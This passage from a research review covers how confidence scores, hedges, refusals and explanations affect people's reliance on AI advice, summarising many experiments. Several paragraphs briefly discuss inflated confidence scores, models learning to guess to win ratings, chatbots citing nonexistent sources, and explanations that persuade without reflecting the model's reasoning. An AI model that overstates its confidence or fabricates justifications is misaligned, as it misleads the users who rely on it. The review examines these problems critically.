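Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores. Decisions followed scores that were both calibrated and transformed significantly more closely than any others, except that in the loan task the difference from scores that were only transformed was not significant. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of the versions with real outcomes.

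But people who follow scores more closely don't necessarily make better decisions. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and decisions, not whether the decisions were good. The loan officers' earnings could have shown this, since they earned money for good decisions and lost it for bad ones, but the paper gives only an average bonus of $0.31 for all participants.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) give more direct evidence for altering scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They trained a model of human behaviour on data about how people respond to advice, then searched for the scores that would lead to the most accurate final answers. The best scores made the AI look more confident than it was, and they improved people's final answers in experiments on paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm and incomes.

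This probably worked because people were underusing good advice. The advice was about 80% accurate, and the participants whose behaviour the researchers modelled were between 64% and 73% accurate alone. With ordinary scores, they reached only 74% to 77%. Anything that made them follow the advice more was likely to help, as with the insurance assessor whose AI was right on 90 claims. But inflated scores did harm in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, where the AI was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than people working alone.

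The best argument for altered scores is that an accurate score can leave people with a false impression. If most users treat 90% as 79%, showing them a true 90% leads them to underestimate how likely the AI is to be right. Designers already choose how to present numbers, and they could reasonably choose the presentation that people understand correctly.

However, people differ in how they weigh probabilities, and an altered score misleads anyone who takes it literally. Suppose a couple have worked out that a marquee for their wedding is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 28%. The true chance is 30%, but Nizri and colleagues' transformation would display about 26%. If the couple took that figure literally, they would decide against the marquee, even though the true chance is high enough to justify hiring it.

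Regular users may also learn to discount altered scores. Suppose someone sees one forecast a day with a score of 90% and a true accuracy of 80%. In a year, about 292 forecasts will be right, instead of the 328 or so she would expect. She is unlikely to notice the difference over the 20 forecasts of an experiment, but she might over a year, and she could then lose trust in the forecasts as well as the scores.

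Designers may not have the user's interests in mind. A company can raise confidence scores to sell a product instead of to improve decisions, which is one of the risks Li and colleagues describe in their work on miscalibrated AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered scores can mislead users and do not recommend the method for practical use.

For now, the case for honest scores is stronger. Nobody in these experiments used altered scores long enough to learn how often they were right, and an outsider can check honest scores against results. Designers can change how they present an honest score. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wrote "times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Words such as "high" and "low" are even simpler, but the designer has to decide where "high" begins, and a user can't tell whether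 it means 75% or 95%.

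## Does it help when an AI says it is unsure?

A confidence score is one way to tell people that an AI may be wrong. Designers can also have the system express doubt in words, mark the doubtful part of an answer, warn users at risky moments, hand tasks back to them, or decline to answer.

All of these are meant to direct the user's attention to the cases that need it. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", keeps the answer and gives her a reason to check it. A mark on a passage shows her which part to check, and a warning interrupts her before she acts. After a handover or a refusal, she has no AI answer, so she must decide alone or look elsewhere.

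When an AI hedges on correct answers, users waste time checking them. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 10 wrong, and hedges on 8 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. A user who spends three minutes checking each hedged answer will need 96 minutes to find 8 errors, and three quarters of the answers she checks will be correct. If she then starts to ignore hedges, as operators ignore alarms that are usually false, she will miss all 10 errors. If the chatbot hedged on only 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones, she would spend 30 minutes checking, but the other 5 errors would carry no warning.

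### Warnings and handovers before chatbots

The older reviews contain little on uncertainty communication, which only three of the 65 papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review address. In one of them, an agent gives full control back to its user and states that it does not know the solution. Mehrotra and colleagues report that this helped users spot flaws in the agent's reasoning and calibrate their trust quickly. But they also list the paper as non-experimental, so it is weak evidence that such handovers help.

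In research on automated vehicles, Azevedo and colleagues found that a system that encouraged or warned drivers when necessary helped them calibrate their trust. The lemon and lavender scents described earlier had a similar effect. Albayram and colleagues tested an automated pothole-spotting aid that made promises about what it could do. Participants then adjusted their trust to the reliability they observed.

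A driver can check a warning by looking at the road, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects usually can't check the answer so directly and has to judge it largely by how it is written.

### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is correct. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, along with each model's ordinary explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing any confidence score. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence scores.

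The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination between 0.75 and 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. So the scores contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that error probably doesn't carry over to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

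In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one included a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

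People believed answers with "I am sure" most, those with "I am somewhat sure" less, and those with "I am not sure" least. They also believed answers with longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long explanations, because developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

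The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence score. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. This simulates a well-designed chatbot, since no participant used one that consistently hedged in the right places. Someone who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

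In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Although their estimates improved, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little about the subjects to find a better one, much like the participants in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment.

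### "I'm not sure, but"

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates for many opening phrases in a simulated trivia task, ranging from 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" to 100% for "I know it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm pretty certain it's" got 80%, although few writers would choose carefully between the two. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 answers for each phrase, so the exact figures are rough.

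*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could check any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot and were right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

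| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and significantly increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. Participants who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system less than those who saw impersonal ones, and were more likely to attribute the doubt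 to the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

The hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to look for answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. This is probably why accuracy rose here but not in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, where participants could check the AI's answers only against their own knowledge.

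But Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Random hedges could still help because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people follow it less was useful.

The researchers' exploratory figures allow a rough estimate of when hedges placed at random would stop helping. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If these effects stayed the same, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right on more than about 74% of questions. For impersonal hedges, which made participants lose more correct answers, the threshold would be about 57%. Hedges can still help people using a more accurate system, but only if they appear mainly on its wrong answers.

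Participants who saw hedges also remained far too willing to accept wrong answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for people who saw answers with a first-person hedge.

### Marks on the doubtful part

If nine of the ten claims in a chatbot's answer are sound, a hedge at the top still casts doubt on all ten, so it seems sensible to mark only the doubtful one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether this helps in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight medical questions much like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were again right half the time. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web.

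There were four groups of 48 participants. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the reasoning that connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

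| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Reported relying on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No uncertainty display significantly changed accuracy. Shading single words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6% against 82.7% with no uncertainty shown) and when it was wrong (57.3% against 51.7%). One possible reason is that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either would do, yet assign a high probability to a false dosage. Seeing mostly pale text may then reassure a reader. The rise in agreement is small, though, and the researchers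 tested many outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The reasoning diagram had a larger effect, which was to make people verify less. Those who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a check and felt they didn't need an outside one. That would be reasonable if its percentages were accurate, but they were the model's own estimates. The researchers knew these might be overconfident and left them largely unchanged to reflect current practice.

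Checking less did little measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant who described verifying everything carefully got half the answers wrong. A display that discourages searching could do more harm when a quick search would give the right answer.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty and different pictures. A bar chart for each reasoning step, for example, might have had different effects from the diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice. Their results are still better evidence about these three designs than about detail in general.

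Other studies of highlighting have had mixed results. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. It also cites Do and colleagues, who found that highlighting text by how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust.

Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that many users don't know what a statement of confidence refers to. Some of the eight people interviewed took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

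The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Some saw confidence labels or percentages, some saw wording that matched the confidence level, and others saw information about sources or nothing extra. The confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people judged the answer and the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, most people said they checked AI answers at least sometimes. They said they mainly looked at other sources and seldom used the AI's stated confidence.

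### When the AI declines to answer

A refusal prevents the user from accepting a wrong answer, but it is useful only if the model refuses the right questions. Among the models Bang and colleagues compared, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but it also refused 56.8% of the questions that could be answered.

Users dislike it when an AI refuses to answer, even if the answer it would otherwise give is false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of them, and it gave some participants a reason, such as "I found conflicting information". Half of the answers it gave were false.

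Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they noticed at least some of the errors, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Taken together, true and false answers scored almost two points higher than refusals on a five-point satisfaction scale. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI refused twice. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant.

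These ratings are weak evidence of what people would do if they needed the answer. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by reading a false reply. Someone who had taken the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice would probably rate that reply differently. But companies often collect ratings before users have found out whether an answer was right, and training models on such ratings may teach the models to guess.

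Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people trust an AI's other answers more when it admits ignorance on some questions, since this might make it seem more careful. Participants did not rate those answers as any more accurate. In this experiment they were right, because half of the remaining answers were false however often the AI refused to answer. If a model refused mainly when it would have been wrong, its other answers would deserve more trust. The experiment does not show whether users would notice.

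### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which protects them when neither they nor the AI knows. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to an AI almost removes this protection.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could consult an AI that almost always gave wrong advice. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without access to the AI and 6% of the time with it. In the second, which used recorded AI responses to avoid technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%.

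The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". In the fifth experiment the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
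|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Their confidence, measured only in the third experiment, averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they had the correct one or could have worked it out.

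Payment made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it less often where they had the choice (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment), and they gave more correct answers. But they still rarely declined to answer, even though it was usually their best option. In the fourth experiment, paid participants would have lost an average of about $0.36 over the six questions with AI and about $0.03 without it, whereas saying "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

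Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Following bad advice lowers accuracy almost by definition, so the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% does not show how AI access affects accuracy in general. If the AI had been right on 80% of such questions, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have benefited. The researchers also deliberately used a weaker model, Step 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

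The researchers argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was so poor. But that depends on what participants could have known. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films had some reason to expect the same here. At least some of this reliance may therefore have been appropriate by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard. However, people consulted the AI less as soon as errors cost them money, which suggests that many already had doubts but had not acted on them.

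The experiments did not compare plain advice with hedged advice. If a chatbot had opened with "I'm not sure", people might have found it easier to admit that they weren't sure either, or they might have taken its guess anyway because they had nothing better.

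## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

With a hedge, users know that an answer may be wrong, but they still have to find out whether it is. With an explanation, they can examine the AI's reasons, and may notice if these are poor and reject the advice. Much of the research on explainable AI (XAI) began with this hope. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021 to develop AI that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage".

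### One loan, four explanations

Suppose a model estimates that an applicant for a $12,000 loan has a 38% chance of defaulting. The bank lends only when the estimate is 30% or lower, so the model recommends refusal. The loan officer could see any of four kinds of explanation.

| Type | What the officer sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 12%. Two missed payments: +20 points. Eight months in current job: +10. Savings: −4. | Which facts moved the estimate? |
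| Similar examples | Of the ten most similar past applicants, four defaulted. | What happened in comparable cases? |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, the estimate would be 28% and the recommendation would be to approve. | What would have to be different? |
| Written reasons | The applicant has missed payments recently and is new in the job, which suggests unstable finances. | Why might the recommendation be right? |

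A program can compute a feature attribution by changing the inputs and observing how the estimate changes. For a text or an image, the attribution usually highlights the words or areas that mattered most. Written reasons come from a language model and may not match how it reached its answer.

Now suppose the officer knows that the bank recorded one of the missed payments by mistake. The feature attribution shows that missed payments mattered most, and the counterfactual shows that removing one would reverse the recommendation, so she has good reason to reject it. The similar examples would help her less, because she would have to notice that those applicants really had missed two payments.

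If she doesn't know about the mistake, each of the four explanations gives her a believable reason to turn down a good applicant. She may then follow the wrong recommendation more readily than if she had seen it without an explanation. Researchers sceptical of explanations expect this to happen often, because they think an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right.

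Spotting a bad reason can also lead her to reject correct advice. If the applicant had a large debt that was missing from the model's data, refusal would be correct even though one of the reasons for it was false. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. An experiment that recorded only the AI's advice and her decision would count her rejection of the advice as underreliance, although she had found a real fault. Morrison and colleagues' measure, mentioned earlier, would also take the faulty explanation into account.

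### A test with evenly matched partners

By 2020 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in those experiments the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would have helped. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people advised by the AI 75%.

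Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each of the 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, compared with 85% to 87% and 67% for people in pilot studies.

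In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted text for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Some supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported the second most likely one. An adaptive version covered both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants who were shown the AI's answer saw it straight away, and participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

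On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which is complementary performance because they did better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any of the three tasks.

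For the beer reviews and the logic questions, the average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. The AI made only 8 errors in each set of reviews and 7 on the logic questions, so the results for wrong advice come from few cases.

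Participants made no more accurate decisions with adaptive explanations written by a person than with machine-made ones, though they liked the human-written ones. Of those who saw the human-written explanations with the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. In a sample of participants' comments, 42% of the people who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read faster.

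This paper's results mostly count against explanations, although Mehrotra and colleagues' review cites the paper both for and against them. The best evidence in their favour is that people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Wang and Yin (2021) studied explanations of which features mattered most in two other tasks, predicting whether offenders would reoffend and what type of forest covered a piece of land. Fok and Weld list both among the tasks in which people and AI together did no better than either alone.

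Whether explanations help also depends on how much room a task leaves for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review data from Bansal and colleagues, along with a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. In the deception-detection study, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could improve on what people managed without them. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations first, so that designers can choose explanations that supply what people are missing.

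### When is checking worth the effort?

Checking many of these explanations took about as much work as solving the original problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that this is why the explanations did not help. They see overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

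Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, a user who checks a wrong answer has a 50% chance of catching the error, and each error she catches is worth $1 to her. Checking one answer is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 = $0.10. If she values the effort of checking at $0.12, she is better off accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation that raises her chance of catching an error to 80% makes checking worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.16, which is more than $0.12, so she has a reason to check.

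An explanation could also help by making the check easier. If it cut the cost of her effort from $0.12 to $0.05, checking would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of catching an error. Higher stakes also make checking more worthwhile. If each error mattered twice as much, checking would be worth $0.20 even without an explanation.

By the same calculation, an explanation can backfire. If it sounds so convincing that she thinks the AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, a check with an 80% chance of success seems worth only $0.08. She then stops checking, even though the explanation has made errors easier to catch. A more accurate AI creates a related problem. If it really is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same check is worth $0.04, so it makes sense for her to accept everything, but she will miss every remaining error.

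Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, overreliance was about the same with and without the drawn route. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the route reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. This mostly fits the account, since a route saves little effort when the maze is easy to solve, but the researchers had also expected the route to help in medium mazes.

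The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, probably because people still had to trace each step through the maze. A route that turned blue after crossing a wall was much easier to check, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. Participants in the last experiment valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

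These experiments are good evidence that people will use an explanation if checking it is easy and worthwhile. But every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which anyone who followed the route carefully could catch. The applicant's file contains nothing like a wall to reveal a mistake, so if the model has misjudged her, the officer may read all four explanations closely and still find nothing wrong.

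### What can a user verify?

Fok and Weld say that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. They collected 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, people given AI explanations did not do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In three more they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence score. In the remaining five, the explanations seemed to be the reason people did better. Those tasks were solving mazes and answering factual or reading questions. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in all five of these results and in none of the other 24.

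The pattern is striking, but the two researchers sorted studies that had already been published, so they may have been more likely to call an explanation verifiable when it had worked. A stronger test would have someone classify the explanations before seeing the results.

The same type of explanation can let people verify one answer but not another. Fok and Weld give two examples that use highlighted text. When an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, it can highlight the sentence in a reliable article that says so, and the reader needs nothing more to verify the answer. When an AI calls a film review positive, it can highlight praise for the special effects. That quotation is also accurate, but it doesn't show that the whole review is positive, and in this example the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

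An explanation of a prediction may reveal a serious error, but it usually can't confirm that the prediction is right. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it highlights a suspicious area inside the lung, she still has to decide whether the area is cancerous. Some other explanations can confirm an answer but can't rule it out. For example, a valid route through a maze proves that the maze has an exit, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

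Predictions about people are even harder to verify. The loan officer can check the applicant's payment record, but whether he repays may depend on an illness or job loss next year, which she cannot foresee from any explanation of today's file.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. A list of every weight in a large model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check a diagnosis. A doctor could, however, be led to the decisive test result by an argument the model produced afterwards, even if that argument didn't describe how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more to developers looking for faults in a model, and to users who want to learn how it tends to behave over many decisions.

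If few explanations can make advice easy to check, designers can instead use cognitive forcing, which tries to make people do the hard work of checking.

### Small effects when the experiments are combined

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest synthesis of this evidence, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between possible answers and researchers recorded how many they got right. All the studies compared separate groups of people, because someone who has already worked with an AI may carry over what they learned.

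Haag expresses effects in standard deviations. If people's scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean an improvement of 5 points.

AI advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). But this combines the benefit of the advice with the benefit of the explanation. When Haag compared explained advice with AI advice alone, the improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). In the example, this improvement would be less than 1 percentage point.

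Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The low-risk result was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. A standard test showed no sign that journals had selectively published successful studies.

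Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The estimated effects on performance were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and only the first was significantly above zero. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The confidence interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be noticeably harmful or helpful.

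Haag suggests that the effects of explanations depend heavily on the setting, because explanations work when their form suits the task, but some of the results fit this less well. Much of the variation among Haag's 68 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice came from five of them. Without those five, the average effect was still only 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent. Most of the experiments may have found the same small effect, with much of the difference between them due to chance.

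The meta-analysis measures classification accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations make trust more appropriate. If an explanation leads people to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, and each changes their final answer, their accuracy stays the same but they overrely on the AI more. Bansal and colleagues found roughly this pattern in two of their three tasks. An average effect close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others.

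The comparison group also varied between studies. In some, people without explanations saw only the AI's answer, while in others they also saw a confidence score. Explanations should have looked more useful in the first kind of study, because a confidence score already helps people decide when to follow the AI.

### When a chatbot justifies its answer

Most language models give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. At least nine of them thought its reasons were a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. Three people who knew more about language models strongly disagreed, and one said the model had learned "to provide answers that look like an explanation".

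The researchers then asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the web themselves.

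| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Quality of justification when the answer was correct (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Quality of justification when the answer was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Without any support, people followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its correct ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched people's own guesses.

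Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated its reasons almost equally good in both cases (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7), so the explanations did little to help them tell good answers from bad. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one after seeing the answer alone, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

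Sources worked better. With them, people followed correct answers more often and wrong answers less often. This fits the argument about verification, since a link lets people check an answer against something outside the AI's own account. But participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more links.

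The best design depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Based on the figures in the table, people would get more answers right with sources alone if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with both an explanation and sources, because they would gain more by accepting correct answers than they would lose by accepting wrong ones. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate chatbot. The comparison is also based only on the number of correct answers, so an organisation worried mainly about false answers might still prefer sources alone.

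All the links in the experiment led to real and relevant pages, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support what they say. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make an answer look more trustworthy without making it easier to check.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them there. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Some people evidently noticed the bad reasoning and rejected the answer, but most still followed it. The contradictions also appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Users would get less of this help from a chatbot that made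 fewer obvious mistakes.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He et al., 2025) used loan decisions to test whether users can better examine an AI's reasons when they can ask about whatever puzzles them. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan et al., 2026) reports that conversational explanations increased people's trust and confidence, but also their overreliance. People also understood less about which features the AI used. The effect was strongest when the explanations sounded fluent and human.

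Samu and colleagues also describe more encouraging results. In a study of damage after disasters, Morrison and colleagues (2023) found that causal explanations helped people reject wrong assessments, but only when the AI located the damage accurately. De Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped groups avoid wrong advice and make more accurate decisions, though the groups took longer and were no better at accepting correct advice. Individuals benefited less, possibly because a group needs only one member to notice a flaw and tell the others.

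### Do explanations make people trust AI more?

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. The studies covered many uses of AI, including health care and justice, but the analysis focused on non-generative systems. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires.

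Like the health studies that Wischnewski and colleagues excluded, this analysis doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust. The positive correlation between explainability and trust could arise because explanations helped people recognise good advice, or because explanations made all advice sound better.

Telling good advice from bad is especially important in medicine, where an explanation that reassures a doctor about a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. Atf and Lewis cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who call it "a false hope" to expect current explanation methods to support decisions about individual patients.

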